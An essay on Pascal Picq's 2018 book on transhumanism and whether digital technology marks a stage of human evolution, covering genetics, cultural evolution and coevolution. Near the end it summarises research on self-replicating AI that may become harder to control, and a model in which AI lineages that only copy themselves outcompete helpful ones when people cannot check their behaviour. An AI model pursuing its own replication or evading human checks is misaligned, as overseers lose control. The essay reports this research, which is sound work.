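# Pascal Picq's "Le nouvel âge de l'humanité" (2018) and the claim that the digital revolution is a stage of human evolution

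## The book, its author and its reception

Allary Éditions published *Le Nouvel âge de l'humanité*, a 331-page book in French by Pascal Picq, on 24 May 2018. Picq is a paleoanthropologist, a scientist who studies fossil humans and their relatives. He argues that digital technology is taking humanity into a new age, as farming and industry did. The subtitle, *Les défis du transhumanisme expliqués à une lycéenne*, means "the challenges of transhumanism explained to a girl in upper secondary school". Transhumanism is the movement to use technology to extend human life and raise human abilities beyond their present limits.

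The book is a conversation between Picq and the student. Neither the publisher nor the agency that sells the foreign rights names her, so she may be real or invented. Books that explain a hard subject to a child are common in French publishing, and Picq had already written two, one on Darwin for "our grandchildren" (2009) and one on human origins for children (2010). The form suits a subject full of unfamiliar words because the student can ask what they mean. Its weakness is that the author usually decides how hard the questions are.

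A search found no full text of the book, so this account is based on the publisher's description and the rights agency's English synopsis. The publisher's description includes one paragraph signed "P.P.", which can be treated as Picq's own words. For the wider argument, this account draws on a 2018 interview with Picq and on his other books and talks.

These sources describe the book differently. In the signed paragraph, Picq writes with some irony about Californian "prophets" who hope to beat the longevity record of Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at the age of 122. He calls their promise the announcement of an anthropological revolution and says that digital technology opens the new age. The publisher, in text outside the signed paragraph, warns that humanity may not survive this era. The 2 Seas Agency, which offers the book abroad as *The New Age For Humanity*, presents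 transhumanism itself as the new era and as the start of "a third coevolution", in which humans and their technologies change one another. The agency's English subtitle also replaces "transhumanism" with "posthumanism", a word that means something else in Picq's paragraph.

Picq's list of earlier ages is the conventional one. In the Paleolithic, or Old Stone Age, people made chipped stone tools and lived by hunting and gathering. It began roughly three million years ago and covers nearly all of the human past. In the Neolithic, which began in the Near East more than 10,000 years ago, people took up farming and herding and settled in villages. The metal ages are those of copper, bronze and iron. The industrial revolutions started in Britain in the late eighteenth century with steam power and factories, and continued a century later with electricity, oil and mass production. They greatly changed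 daily life. *Soudain, le développement* (Silve and Stieglitz, 2022), a review of an economic history by Oded Galor, notes that over the past two hundred years life expectancy has doubled and income per head in the industrialised countries has grown twentyfold.

Archaeologists and historians define these periods by what people made and how they fed themselves. From the Neolithic onwards, all of them fall within the history of a single species, *Homo sapiens*. A further age of this kind would therefore not necessarily be a stage of evolution.

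### From hominid skulls to popular science

Picq was born in 1954 and studied theoretical physics and prehistoric archaeology in parallel at two Paris universities, according to *Pascal PICQ*, a profile on Hominides, a French website about human origins. After a doctorate in paleontology, he went to Duke University Medical Center in the United States, where he stayed on as a research associate and taught anatomy. He studied the skulls of hominids (humans, their ancestors and the great apes) to learn what the parts of the skull do and how natural and sexual selection shaped them. CNRS Éditions lists his monograph on the hominid jaw joint in its series *Cahiers de Paléoanthropologie*.

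Publicity for Picq's books and talks often misstates his rank at the Collège de France, the Paris research institution whose professors give public lectures. He was a *maître de conférences*, a lecturer, from 1991, and Herder's author note *Pascal Picq* adds that the assembly of professors never elected him and that he did research there without teaching. The English page for his earlier book *Who will take power?* (2017) calls him both a lecturer and the holder of the chair of paleoanthropology and prehistory, while PCA-STREAM's *Pascal Picq* calls him a professor. Yves Coppens, one of the scientists who described the fossil Lucy, held that chair from 1983 to 2005, according to the Collège de France's page *Yves Coppens*. The error probably arose in translation, since a lecturer attached to a chair is easy to mistake for its holder.

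*Paléoanthropologie et préhistoire*, Coppens's report on the teaching year 2004–05, lists Picq as a lecturer and summarises a guest talk he gave in Coppens's seminar on 17 May 2005. Picq said that the human lineage is full of gaps. He asked for a new "evolutionary anthropology" that would pay more attention to animal behaviour and the social environment, and he complained of things that researchers do not want to know, such as how to get past the old picture of a missing link. Following the American paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould, he granted that evolution can go quickly, but he insisted that it still takes time. That remark is a little hard to reconcile with his 2018 book, which places smartphones and algorithms in the same sequence as the Paleolithic. Coppens described cultural history that year as long periods without innovation, broken by very short periods with a great deal of it.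 Picq's sequence of ages fits that description well enough, as long as it is a sequence of cultures.

By then Picq had a second career as a popular author, and much of his work concerned apes. In a 2001 radio interview that Hominides reproduces, he argued that humans do not descend from today's apes and that no living ape is less evolved than we are. He pointed out that chimpanzees also use tools, hunt, share food and show empathy. He thought the most likely explanation was that the last common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans, six or seven million years ago, already had these traits. He has also campaigned against medical experiments on great apes.

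The same year, Picq published his largest scholarly work for a general public, *Aux origines de l'humanité*, two volumes that he edited with Coppens. *Analyse de livre de : Y. Coppens et P. Picq* (de Beaune, 2002) reviewed it for the magazine *Pour la science*, and Friedberg (2003) reviewed it for a journal of environmental research. Friedberg regretted that the editors presented so many competing hypotheses and left readers to sort through them alone. Judging by its description, the 2018 book would not draw this complaint, because a single author explains a single thesis to a student.

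### Transhumanism and posthumanism

In *Une histoire française du transhumanisme*, a review of a book by the historian Alexandre Moatti, Stanislas Deprez writes that the transhumanist movement arose in the United States in the 1990s under the influence of the philosopher Max More. Moatti traces the word "transhumanism" to Jean Coutrot, a French engineer of the 1930s. More was a libertarian who distrusted the state, and Deprez faults Moatti for treating the libertarian wing as the whole movement. By 2020, Deprez argues, the dominant wing was "technoprogressive", meaning that it was social-democratic and wanted everybody to have access to the means of enhancement.

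In *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain*, the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier (2023) goes through transhumanist hopes in the order of a human life: artificial wombs and cloning in place of birth, drugs that act on the brain to end suffering, tiny robots that destroy tumours, repairs to DNA, and treatments for ageing. Last comes death, which some hope to escape by copying the brain's contents onto a computer. Besnier objects that a being without birth, suffering, illness, ageing or death would no longer be human, so the programme amounts to abolishing the people it is meant to help. The Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois disagreed. According to Deprez's *Humain, transhumain*, he held that humans have always been technical beings, "natural cyborgs", and that the wish not to die of illness or old age follows from the ordinary desire to go on living.

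"Posthumanism" is the more ambiguous term. Some authors use it as a synonym for transhumanism. Others, Deprez explains, use it for a later condition in which technology has improved humans so much that they have nothing left in common with us. In literary theory and gender studies, it is a way of thinking that no longer puts the human at the centre, and it does not require anyone to enhance their body. Herbrechter (2025) works in this last tradition and asks what ethics and politics it would call for in the face of climate change, migration or autonomous artificial intelligence.

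Picq's use is close to the second. In the paragraph he signed, he treats transhumanism as a programme and posthumanism as its declared goal, which he describes as the use of human creative genius to go beyond the human condition. "Posthumanism" has this meaning from here on. The publisher presents transhumanism as the outcome of millions of years of evolution and posthumanism as a break. Besnier would place the break earlier, at transhumanism itself. He argues that transhumanists who wait for a conscious machine to change everything are asking for a leap, which is the opposite of progress because progress preserves what it improves. On that view, transhumanism cannot be the natural continuation of human evolution, even if posthumanism is worse.

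The book came out during a boom of French interest in transhumanism. Deprez wrote in January 2018 that the subject, little known a few years before, was now in fashion, with countless broadcasts and special issues. He mentioned Google's ambition to "kill death" and the belief that machines would soon out-think people. The philosopher Luc Ferry, a former education minister, published *La révolution transhumaniste* in 2016, and a paperback edition followed a year later (Ferry, 2017). Also in 2016, Besnier and Laurent Alexandre, a doctor and businessman who wants France to embrace artificial intelligence, debated twelve questions about transhumanism in a joint book. *Le transhumanisme* (2020), a reading list from the University of Lille's library, includes twelve printed books from 2016 to 2018.

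On 13 July 2017 France Inter, the main public radio station, held a midday debate titled "Demain, tous transhumains ?" ("Tomorrow, all transhuman?"), with Alexandre among the guests. The Chimpanzés du futur, in *France Inter soutient les inhumains* (2017), protested that the station had invited only supporters of technology. These campaigners had taken their name from a taunt. In Besnier's summary of Alexandre's view, people who miss the train of artificial intelligence will be the "chimpanzees of the future". Other critics attacked the science. An opinion piece in the magazine of the CNRS, the French national research organisation, had "from illusion to imposture" in its title (CNRS Le Journal's *Transhumanisme*) and recommended a similarly critical book from March 2018.

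The idea that the species was entering a new stage was thus circulating before Picq's book could have spread it. Eight days after the book came out, Picord (2018) told readers of a Guadeloupe newspaper, in the editorial *Un stade nouveau de l'espèce humaine*, that Californian laboratories might matter more to their future than seaweed on the beaches or a crisis at the hospital. The editorial does not mention Picq. There were many books on the subject, mostly by philosophers, doctors or campaigners. As a palaeoanthropologist, Picq could compare the promised changes with several million years of fossils.

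### Reception

The rights agency reports sales of over 6,000 copies but gives no date for the figure. It has an interest in reporting high sales, but there is no particular reason to doubt the number.

Three extracts from reviews accompany the figure. *Trends-Tendances*, a Belgian business weekly, called the essay "both dizzying and accessible to all". The extract from *Anthropotechnie* is only "Abundant work". The longest is from *Le Combat Oculaire*, whose reviewer thought the book "accessible, understandable, and as unbiased as possible" and a good starting point for understanding where posthumanism begins.

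A limited search found none of these reviews in full. The extracts show that each reviewer wrote at least one sentence that helps to sell the book, but not what the rest of the review was like. "Abundant" might begin a compliment or a complaint about length, and a reviewer who praises the book's clarity may still reject its thesis. Two of the three extracts are about how easy the book is to read, and none addresses whether Picq is right about evolution.

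The same search found no press or radio interview about the book, no academic citation and no translation, and the agency's page lists no foreign edition. Some of these may still exist, since much French radio and newspaper material from 2018 is hard to find online. The closest thing to an interview is a conversation in the 2018 corporate report of the software company Dassault Systèmes, *Are machines, like animals, governed by the laws of evolution?*, in which Picq makes much of the same argument without mentioning the book. The Grenoble group Pièces et main d'œuvre, which opposes Picq's views on technology, calls him a mouthpiece of the ruling technocracy.

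There is little other evidence of the book's reception. It is not on the Lille reading list, though that is only one library's selection. The bibliography on Hominides also omits it while listing titles by Picq from 2017, 2019 and 2020, but that site is about prehistory and omits *Who will take power?* as well. The book seems to have found a modest general readership and had little visible influence on scholarship.

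Picq has kept using the book's title phrase. According to the summary of *L'IA et le nouvel âge des intelligences*, his lecture on artificial intelligence at the University of Nantes, we have entered "un nouvel âge de l'humanité". The summary describes him as a former researcher at Duke and the Collège de France. In the lecture, the new age calls for an anthropology of human, animal and artificial intelligences. Unlike the book, the summary does not mention transhumanism.

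## Picq's case for a new age of humanity

Picq claims that new technologies have carried humanity through a series of ages and that digital technology is opening another. He also claims that these changes belong to evolution as well as to history, because the techniques people invent then change their bodies and minds. His argument needs this second claim, because without it the digital age would be a matter of economic history, on which a paleoanthropologist has no particular expertise.

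### The series of ages

The paragraph Picq signed for the 2018 book lists the ages without arguing for them. He had given his reasoning a year earlier, on the English page for *Who will take power?*. Some two million years ago, Picq wrote, fire and bifacial tools (stones chipped on both sides) changed the physiology and mental capacities of the first humans. Today nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science let people improve their bodies and minds. Picq sees little new in this, because the change is wider and faster but the mechanisms behind it are the same. He therefore treats the ages as repeated cases of one process, and adds the next one to the list on that basis.

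The number of ages in Picq's scheme varies. The signed paragraph lists five, including the digital one. The English page for the 2017 book gives seven, from *Homo erectus* to "improved man". That page may describe an earlier plan for the book, because a hostile reviewer at Pièces et main d'œuvre who read it found three parts and no division into seven periods. The first part surveys monkeys and apes, the second compares chimpanzee politics with that of French presidents, and only the third deals with robots.

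Picq (2021) gave the fullest version of the argument in *Urban Co-evolutions*, an interview with the Paris architects PCA-STREAM. He rejects the nineteenth-century picture of evolution as steady progress towards *Homo sapiens* and Western civilisation. He favours punctuated equilibrium, the theory of Stephen Jay Gould and others that species stay much the same for long periods and change in short bursts. Picq thinks civilisations follow the same pattern and generally shift within one or two decades.

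One of Picq's examples is the metal ages, when towns with influence over half a continent appeared in the Middle East within a few centuries. The change left few archaeological traces, and Picq takes from Gould the idea that such a gap may mean a transition was too quick to leave much behind. Another is what historians call the Axial Age, around the first millennium BCE, when large states and lasting systems of religion and philosophy arose in regions as far apart as China, India and the Middle East. Picq compares this with convergence in biology, where unrelated lineages evolve similar adaptations.

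Picq illustrates the industrial age with the Lunar Society, a group of friends who met near Birmingham at each full moon from 1765. They included James Watt, the manufacturer Matthew Boulton, the potter Josiah Wedgwood and Charles Darwin's grandfather Erasmus. According to Picq, they built the first mechanised factory and then the first workers' housing estate because they understood that new means of production would change society.

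According to Picq, a new age brings a new way of working, a new organisation of society and a new picture of the world. He sees these signs today in remote work, online platforms and changes that reach the whole planet at once. The simultaneous global changes are his best reason for thinking that the present is unusual, since earlier ages spread from region to region over centuries.

Picq's own material raises two difficulties. The first is Göbekli Tepe, a monumental site in Anatolia that he dates to around twelve thousand years ago. Hunter-gatherers built it before anyone there farmed, so in this case shared belief and large-scale organisation came before the new way of producing food. That does not fit easily with a list of ages that begin with new technologies. The second is the length of the bursts. In the fossil record, a "short" burst can last tens of thousands of years, while Picq's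 bursts last one or two decades. He uses the pattern of Gould's theory but not its timescale, which is reasonable for a history of civilisations but gives that history no extra support from paleontology.

Picq also declines to say where the change leads. He says that evolutionists, unlike futurists, do not predict what will happen and can only recognise that the conditions for change are in place. He calls such a situation an "algorithm", meaning a process that must produce some result, although nobody knows which. This is honest, but it makes the claim hard to test, because almost any large change in the coming decades would support it.

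### Three coevolutions

Picq makes the second part of the argument most clearly in the Dassault Systèmes interview, where he begins by distinguishing coevolution from what he calls co-adaptation. His example of co-adaptation is the orchid and the butterfly, which feeds on nectar at the bottom of a long tube in the flower. Butterflies with longer tongues reach more nectar, and flowers with deeper tubes make the butterfly press closer and carry off more pollen, so both tongue and tube lengthen over many generations. The two species come to depend on each other, and Picq adds that if one disappeared, the other would too.

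For Picq, coevolution involves more than two species. One species does a service for a second, which does a service for a third, and so on. When variation and selection change one species, the effects spread to the species it interacts with and then to the whole ecosystem. The distinction between a pair and a chain is Picq's own, since most biologists would call the orchid and the butterfly a textbook case of coevolution. It matters to his case because he can easily extend a web of mutual effects to include tools, firms and machines.

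Picq calls this web among all living organisms the first coevolution. It has never stopped, and humans are still part of it. His example is the microbiota, the microorganisms that live in and on the human body and change along with their hosts. He says medicine is now rediscovering them, partly with the help of artificial intelligence.

Picq holds that the second coevolution is exclusively human. Technical and cultural innovations change what people eat, how they produce and trade, and how they live together, and these changes affect the human body. Picq calls humans a very malleable species that can change quickly in form, physiology and cognition. He does not say whether he means inherited changes or changes within a lifetime, such as growing taller on a better diet. It is a little surprising that he limits this process to humans, because he has spent much of his career pointing out that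 chimpanzees also use tools. He might answer that tool use has not visibly changed chimpanzees' bodies.

The third coevolution, in his words, is "on the verge of occurring".

### Fire and cooking

Fire is the best case for the second coevolution. According to the publisher's summary of Picq's *Premiers hommes*, a history of human origins, *Homo erectus* emerged about 1.9 million years ago and marked a turning point in the history of life. Its technical and cultural innovations, such as fire and cooking, interacted with its biological evolution and changed its body, brain and society.

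In rough outline, the process would start with cooking, a technique that one generation can teach to the next. Heat softens meat and roots and begins to break them down, so the same food yields more energy for less chewing and digestion. Individuals born with smaller teeth, lighter jaws and a shorter gut would then no longer go hungry, and they would save the energy that larger organs use. Some of that energy can support a bigger brain, which in a modern adult uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest.

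Cooking also changes social life. Somebody has to collect fuel and guard the fire, and people waiting for a meal to cook must be able to trust one another not to steal it. That favours cooperation and communication, and the summary of *Premiers hommes* names language as one of the means by which the innovations took effect. People who communicate better can in turn make better tools and teach better cooking. This feedback, together with cooking's effects on the body, makes it a case of coevolution rather than an ordinary invention.

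The anatomy fits this account better than the archaeology does. Techno-Science's *Did cooking make us human?* (Adrien, 2024) notes that humans have a small digestive system compared with other primates and that jaws and teeth shrank at about the time *Homo erectus* appeared. But the earliest traces of controlled fire, such as ash deep inside Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, are only about a million years old. Clearer signs of cooking, including heated fish remains at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, date from 780,000 years ago. That leaves some 900,000 years between the changes in the body and the first evidence of the fire that supposedly caused them. Traces of small fires rarely survive that long, so the gap does not refute the hypothesis, but the article concludes that it remains open to debate.

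However, Picq's case does not depend on when cooking began. He named stone tools together with fire, and cutting or pounding food also makes it easier to chew. If tools caused the early changes and fire came later, technique would still have changed the body.

Picq's second coevolution is close to the mainstream of his field, though he goes further with the third. According to the Collège de France's *Digital publication of the opening lecture in English by Pr Jean-Jacques Hublin*, the growth of the brain allowed ever greater social and technical complexity, which then directly influenced biological evolution. Hublin is a paleoanthropologist, and the page describes human evolution as a constant interaction between the biological and the cultural.

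### What the third coevolution would change

Picq's clearest statement about the third coevolution concerns other species. He told Dassault Systèmes that new technologies will completely transform people's relationships with ecosystems and their knowledge of other living things. His example is One Health, an initiative that combines human medicine, veterinary medicine and new technologies to deal with emerging diseases that might cause a pandemic. He says this convergence will lead to "another form of evolution".

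He does not explain how, but his idea of a chain suggests an answer. Many new human diseases come from animals. If sensors and genetic sequencing detect a virus in a poultry flock, a vet can stop it before it reaches the farm's workers. The technology then changes which microbes spread, and so the conditions in which birds and people live. Repeated across the world for long enough, this could affect the evolution of microbes, birds and people. This is perhaps the strongest form of the third coevolution, because its members are alive and reproduce, as they do in the first.

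Picq also says that platform economies are leading businesses into new "entrepreneurial ecosystems", and he mentions the internet of things (everyday objects connected to a network) and blockchain (shared digital records that no single firm has to control). He sees part of artificial intelligence, with its connected objects and learning algorithms, as moving towards "artificial Darwinism". In summary, he says that we have entered a "Darwinian digital space". He makes these remarks in the interview before introducing the third coevolution, and he never says outright that they are part of it. They probably are, since he also expects questions about coevolution to arise as machines interact more with humans.

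Picq had already written about a Darwinian digital space in his 2017 book, but in darker terms. As quoted by Pièces et main d'œuvre, he describes it as containing work robots, chatbots, social robots and ever more interconnected objects, and as increasingly escaping human control. In the same book, he takes a mechanism from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, in which inventors act like biological variation, because they produce novelties that follow no overall plan, and entrepreneurs act like selection. A novelty that succeeds changes the environment in which later ones compete.

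The Darwinian comparison fits apps better than learning algorithms. Developers release many versions of an app, users keep some and drop others, and rivals copy whatever lasts. In most deep learning, training gradually adjusts a single network to reduce its errors, with no population of competitors. But Picq claims only that "a section of AI" is becoming Darwinian, which is easier to defend, since some programs do breed and select their own variants.

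Picq's other link between machines and life is that engineers take inspiration from nature. He says that self-driving cars use algorithms modelled on swarms of insects, schools of fish and flocks of birds, and that roboticists learn from how small children begin to walk and talk. That may well be true, but it supports his case less than he seems to think, because engineers can copy a solution from nature without the copy becoming part of an evolutionary process.

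### Where transhumanism fits

The 2018 book presents itself as an explanation of transhumanism, but transhumanism's place in its argument is unclear. Allary Éditions describes transhumanism as a product of evolution, and the 2 Seas Agency describes it as the way into the third coevolution. In the interview, Picq says something close to the opposite. He says transhumanists believe that humans had reached their peak in lifespan, health, cognition and physiology by the late twentieth century, and that any further progress must come from adding technology to the body. He contrasts the third coevolution with this view and says, "I don't believe that is what will happen."

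Picq's signed paragraph is compatible with either reading because it presents transhumanism as a promise, and its irony makes his position harder to determine. He writes that the magic of the "digital fairy" lets humans escape their condition as two-legged caterpillars still stuck in the threads of evolution. This sounds more like a parody of a sales pitch than enthusiasm, though a reader could take it for the latter.

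Picq's statements are not entirely consistent. In the 2017 passage about the god on Olympus, he says in his own voice that human bodies and minds have reached the limits of their "natural" evolution and that technology now lets people improve them. A year later, he attributes almost the same idea to the transhumanists and rejects their conclusion. He may have changed his mind, or he may have put "natural" in quotation marks in 2017 because he already did not fully endorse the idea.

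The interview is the better guide to Picq's position because it is the only one of these texts in which he explains the three coevolutions himself. On that reading, transhumanists are right that a large change is under way but wrongly expect it to produce better individuals, whereas Picq expects it to produce different relationships between humans, other species and machines. However, the interview may reflect his next book as much as this one. When Dassault Systèmes reposted it in June 2019, the introduction presented Picq as the author of *Artificial Intelligence and the Chimpanzees of the Future*, which had come out early that year.

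### From the 2017 book to the Nantes lecture

Picq had set out the main elements of his argument a year before *Le Nouvel âge de l'humanité*. "A new phase of human evolution has just begun", he wrote on page 10 of the 2017 book, in a sentence that Pièces et main d'œuvre quoted in order to attack it. He said the book's central question was how to live with new artificial intelligences so as to secure a better future. His answer was "augmented intelligence", and he thought that people who could not understand the minds of apes would be helpless before those of machines. Of the texts discussed here, the 2018 ones are the first to mention a third coevolution.

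Picq's 2019 book on artificial intelligence, published by Odile Jacob with the subtitle "For an Anthropology of Intelligence", developed the comparison between minds. Picq had outlined the idea to Dassault Systèmes. He said that fifty years earlier, behaviourists studied what animals did and ignored what went on in their brains, until cognitive science opened the "black box". He thinks research on artificial intelligence is at a similar point, because people can see the machines' results but not how they work. His two newer titles on Odile Jacob's list are about women, one on their place in history and the other on male violence.

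The publisher's text for *Sapiens face à sapiens*, also from 2019, again announces an unprecedented phase of human evolution, but it lists the digital revolution alongside mass urbanisation, a damaged planet and new discoveries about extinct human species. The book's question is whether *Homo sapiens* can adapt to the consequences of its own success, and one heading even raises the question of whether we have left the Neolithic. Picq had drawn a similar lesson from Darwin in a 2016 interview, which he reprinted in the 2017 book: what made a species successful may not be enough once that success has changed its world. This is a more convincing reason to consult an evolutionist than the list of ages, and it does not require a digital stage of evolution.

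By 2021 Picq had also changed the starting date. In *Urban Co-evolutions*, he says that a new period of humanity's evolution began in 2007, when most people came to live in towns. He does not mention the first iPhone, which went on sale that year. He wants a "policy of coevolution", in which residents and officials reshape their cities together with the help of digital networks. This extends the term from biological examples such as orchids to local democracy.

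In the lecture at Nantes, Picq reuses the title phrase of 2018 with a different meaning. The university's page does not date the lecture, but the recording was online by March 2026. He argues that people should recognise the many kinds of intelligence on Earth instead of looking for it on other planets. He describes the human brain as above all a social organ, made for exchanges with other intelligences, and asks what happens to it when people submit to networks and to "algorithms of attention", the software that selects what they see in order to keep them looking. In 2018 he introduced the new age with a promise of very long life, but in the lecture he begins with a worry about what people do with their minds.

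## Whether the digital revolution is a stage of human evolution

Picq calls the digital age a phase of human evolution without saying what has to evolve. He could mean human genes or human culture. He could also mean an evolutionary transition, a change in the unit that reproduces and undergoes selection, such as the step from single cells to multicellular organisms. The genetic claim is almost certainly wrong. The cultural claim is right but weaker than it seems, and the transition claim is a conjecture that some biologists now take seriously.

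### Genetic change

Natural selection changes a population when carriers of one version of a gene leave more surviving children than carriers of another. A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows roughly how long this takes.

Suppose that a variant makes up 1% of the copies of some gene in a population, and that it has a 5% advantage in each generation. The odds of the variant (its share divided by the share of everything else) start at 1 to 99, and each generation multiplies them by 1.05. The variant reaches 50% when the odds are 1 to 1, which means that they must grow 99-fold:

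1.05ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05 ≈ 94 generations

At 25 years per generation, that is about 2,400 years. Personal computers have existed for about two generations, in which time the variant would have risen from 1% to about 1.1%. A 5% advantage is large for a single human gene variant. Even an extraordinary advantage of 50% would need about eleven generations, or nearly three centuries.

Lactase persistence is a real case of the same process. Most mammals stop making lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, after weaning, but some people carry a gene variant that keeps them making it for life. Where herders drank milk, these people got more food from the same animals and left more descendants. *Darwin in Mind*, a review of evolutionary psychology, treats it as settled that dairy farming created the conditions for such variants to spread. It also reports that people from populations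 with starchy diets have, on average, more copies of a gene for a starch-digesting enzyme in saliva. Biologists call this process gene–culture coevolution, in which culture changes which genes are favourable and genes in turn affect culture.

*The Role of Canalization and Plasticity in the Evolution of Musical Creativity* explains that a cultural environment becomes a source of selection only when it is stable for many generations. Dairying met this condition because milk stayed the same for thousands of years, but digital technology has changed within a single generation. Picq could answer that some features of digital life, such as meeting partners online, may last and may already affect who has children with whom. That is possible, but two generations are far too few to show it.

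Much of the change Picq has in mind may happen within a single lifetime. Children who spend their days indoors, over books or screens, are more likely to become short-sighted. The way they live changes their eyes, but they do not pass the change on in their genes.

Short-sightedness also shows why modern technology may affect genes less than fire did. People can correct their eyesight with glasses instead of waiting for natural selection to improve it. The economist Timothy Waring and the ecologist Zachary Wood have built a theory of human evolution around cases like this. Their 2021 paper, *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, concluded that culture is probably driving human evolution and that it increasingly bypasses genes, a process they call cultural preemption. For example, where people now consume more dairy than their genes can cope with, they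 take lactase pills or buy something else, so the variant that lets adults digest milk no longer gives its carriers much of an advantage.

Picq wrote in 2017 that technology changes humans today by the same mechanisms as in the time of *Homo erectus*. If Waring and Wood are right, the mechanism has largely changed. Cooking and dairying reshaped bodies because people had no quicker solution, and a technology that supplies quicker solutions reduces the selection pressure. Genes can still drift as a result. A caesarean section saves women who would once have died in childbirth, and a daughter born that way is more likely to need one herself. But this is evolution through the removal of selection, and surgery contributes to it more than software does.

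Gene editing, one of the transhumanists' hopes, could speed up human evolution because it does not depend on some families having more children than others. But it remains rare, and it would be a biological revolution rather than a digital one, even though it uses computers.

### Cultural evolution

Culture here means everything people learn from one another, including languages, recipes, laws and techniques. Fogarty and Otto (2024) argue in *Signatures of selection with cultural interference* that culture is a system of inheritance in its own right, not just part of the environment in which genes evolve. Ideas vary, people copy some more than others, and the popular ones accumulate.

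Culture can change much faster than genes, and a formula from animal breeding shows why. In a preprint, Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, write the change in a trait over time as

ΔZ = h²S ÷ G

Here h² is heritability, the share of the variation that comes from inheritance. S is the strength of selection, or how far those who get copied differ from the average. G is the generation time. For genes, G is at least one or two decades. For culture, it is the time between learning something and passing it on, which can be a few seconds. Someone who watches a video of a new way to fold a shirt and immediately forwards it to a friend has completed a cultural generation.

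By this measure, digital technology has had an enormous effect on cultural evolution. It shortens G and lets people copy strangers on the other side of the world. Picq's series of ages makes good sense as a series of cultural changes, and the digital age belongs in it.

If any big change in culture is a stage of evolution, then printing, the telegraph and television were stages too, because they all changed how fast ideas spread. "Evolution" would then be another word for history, and Picq's claim needs it to mean more than that. Some philosophers would object even to calling cultural change "evolution". Kim Sterelny points out that people usually learn a skill from several others and from their own trial and error, so a cultural trait often has no identifiable parent. If so, selection may explain little of how culture changes.

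A better argument for a digital stage, though Picq does not make it in these terms, is that machines now do some of the inventing and choosing in human culture. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. A printing press copies whatever the printer puts into it, but a recommendation algorithm chooses what millions of people will see, and a language model writes new text for them to read. This changes how culture is inherited as well as what it contains. A stage defined this way would begin with learning algorithms, some years after the personal computer.

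### Coevolution in the strict sense

Picq calls what is happening coevolution, a claim that can be checked against biologists' definition of the term. The ecologist Daniel Janzen published a letter titled "When is it coevolution?" in the journal *Evolution* in 1980. The Molecular Ecologist's *Don’t ask “When is it coevolution?” — ask “How is it coevolution?”* (2023) reproduces his definition: a trait in one population evolves in response to a trait in a second population, and the second population then evolves in response to that change. Two species that suit each other have not necessarily coevolved, since they may have acquired their matching traits separately.

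Picq's orchid and butterfly can meet Janzen's definition. Dairy farmers and cows can more or less meet it too, because people bred cattle for milk and then evolved to digest it. People and smartphones do not meet it, because although manufacturers redesign phones to suit people's habits, phones do not reproduce, and there is no sign of a genetic response in their owners. New habits could count as the human response only if "evolve" meant something different from what Janzen meant by it.

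An essay in The Molecular Ecologist argues that Janzen's definition is too narrow. It cites earlier work by Paul Ehrlich and Peter Raven on butterflies and plants, which showed that interactions between species can shape the diversity of life without the tight back-and-forth that Janzen required. This helps Picq, whose chain of many species would have trouble meeting Janzen's definition, but it does not help him with machines, because the butterflies and plants were all living populations.

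Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Evolvable AI*, a paper of April 2026, that artificial intelligence capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide which systems get copied, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems spread by themselves and the environment does the selecting. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who is less alarmed, replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that humans set the benchmarks and control reproduction in the existing breeder cases, which makes this domestication. He may well be right, but domestication would not rule out coevolution, as the example of cows shows. However, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Müller and colleagues fear that breeding AI for intelligence, unlike breeding cows for milk, makes it harder to control.

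*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mathematically models strict coevolution between people and machines. In the model, a human population and competing lineages of AI systems affect how fast each other reproduce. An AI system can spend some of its resources on helping humans or use them all to copy itself. Because helping leaves fewer resources for copying, the lineages that only copy themselves win out if all humans benefit from the help and then support all AI systems equally.

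Helping can still benefit a lineage because its systems tend to fail together. They may share software and hardware, so a single fault can stop thousands of them at once, and people must then restore them. Helpfulness slows a lineage's growth in normal times, but it lets the lineage survive these failures if people restore helpful systems first. Lo and Zhao find that helping loses this advantage if people can't reliably tell which systems have been helpful, or if the systems learn to restore themselves.

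Humans also evolve in the model. Checking how each system has behaved takes effort, but everybody shares the benefits, so selection can favour people who leave the checking to others. With fewer checks, being helpful gives AI lineages less of an advantage, and they change in turn, which fits Janzen's definition of coevolution. The model contains no evidence that any human population has changed in this way. Such change in humans would be limited by generation time, as it is for any other gene. A human generation takes about 25 years, while a new generation of AI models can appear within months.

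### Evolutionary transitions

Biologists reserve the term "evolutionary transition in individuality" for changes much rarer than a new tool or habit, such as when cells that once lived alone became parts of animals and plants. Those cells can now mostly reproduce only as part of the whole organism, and selection acts on that whole. If digital technology were causing a change like this, Picq's word "stage" would understate it.

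Waring and Wood think that a transition is under way, although they do not attribute it to computers. They argue that culture adapts faster than genes, so people come to depend more on what they learn and less on what they inherit biologically. Culture also belongs to groups, and nobody can run a hospital or a sewage system alone, so a person's chances in life depend more and more on the group. In the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, which reports their 2025 paper in *BioScience*, Waring asks what matters more to your life, your genes or the country you live in. In the far future, if the process were ever complete, societies might be the evolving individuals.

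In the preprint, Waring and Wood propose two measures of how far this has gone. One compares how much of the variation in people's traits comes from culture and how much from genes. The other is the share of the differences in survival and reproduction that depends on which group people belong to. Both would start near zero and approach one as the transition finished. They believe humanity has recently entered the last of three stages, in which culture solves problems before genes can respond. This claim is about as close as the biological literature comes to Picq's new age. But they write that the transition is "far from complete" and that genes still play an overwhelmingly large part in human traits. They estimate the current stage from examples and do not calculate either measure for any population.

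The preprint's examples are mostly medical, such as caesareans, fertility treatment and surrogacy. In the preprint, communication technology is mainly a source of trouble. Together with labour-saving devices, it reduces the need to work with other people and leaves some people isolated and depressed, and the cultural remedy is therapy and antidepressants. Waring and Wood trace this process far back into prehistory. If they are right, digital technology is a recent part of a very long change, and there is no particular reason to start a new age with it.

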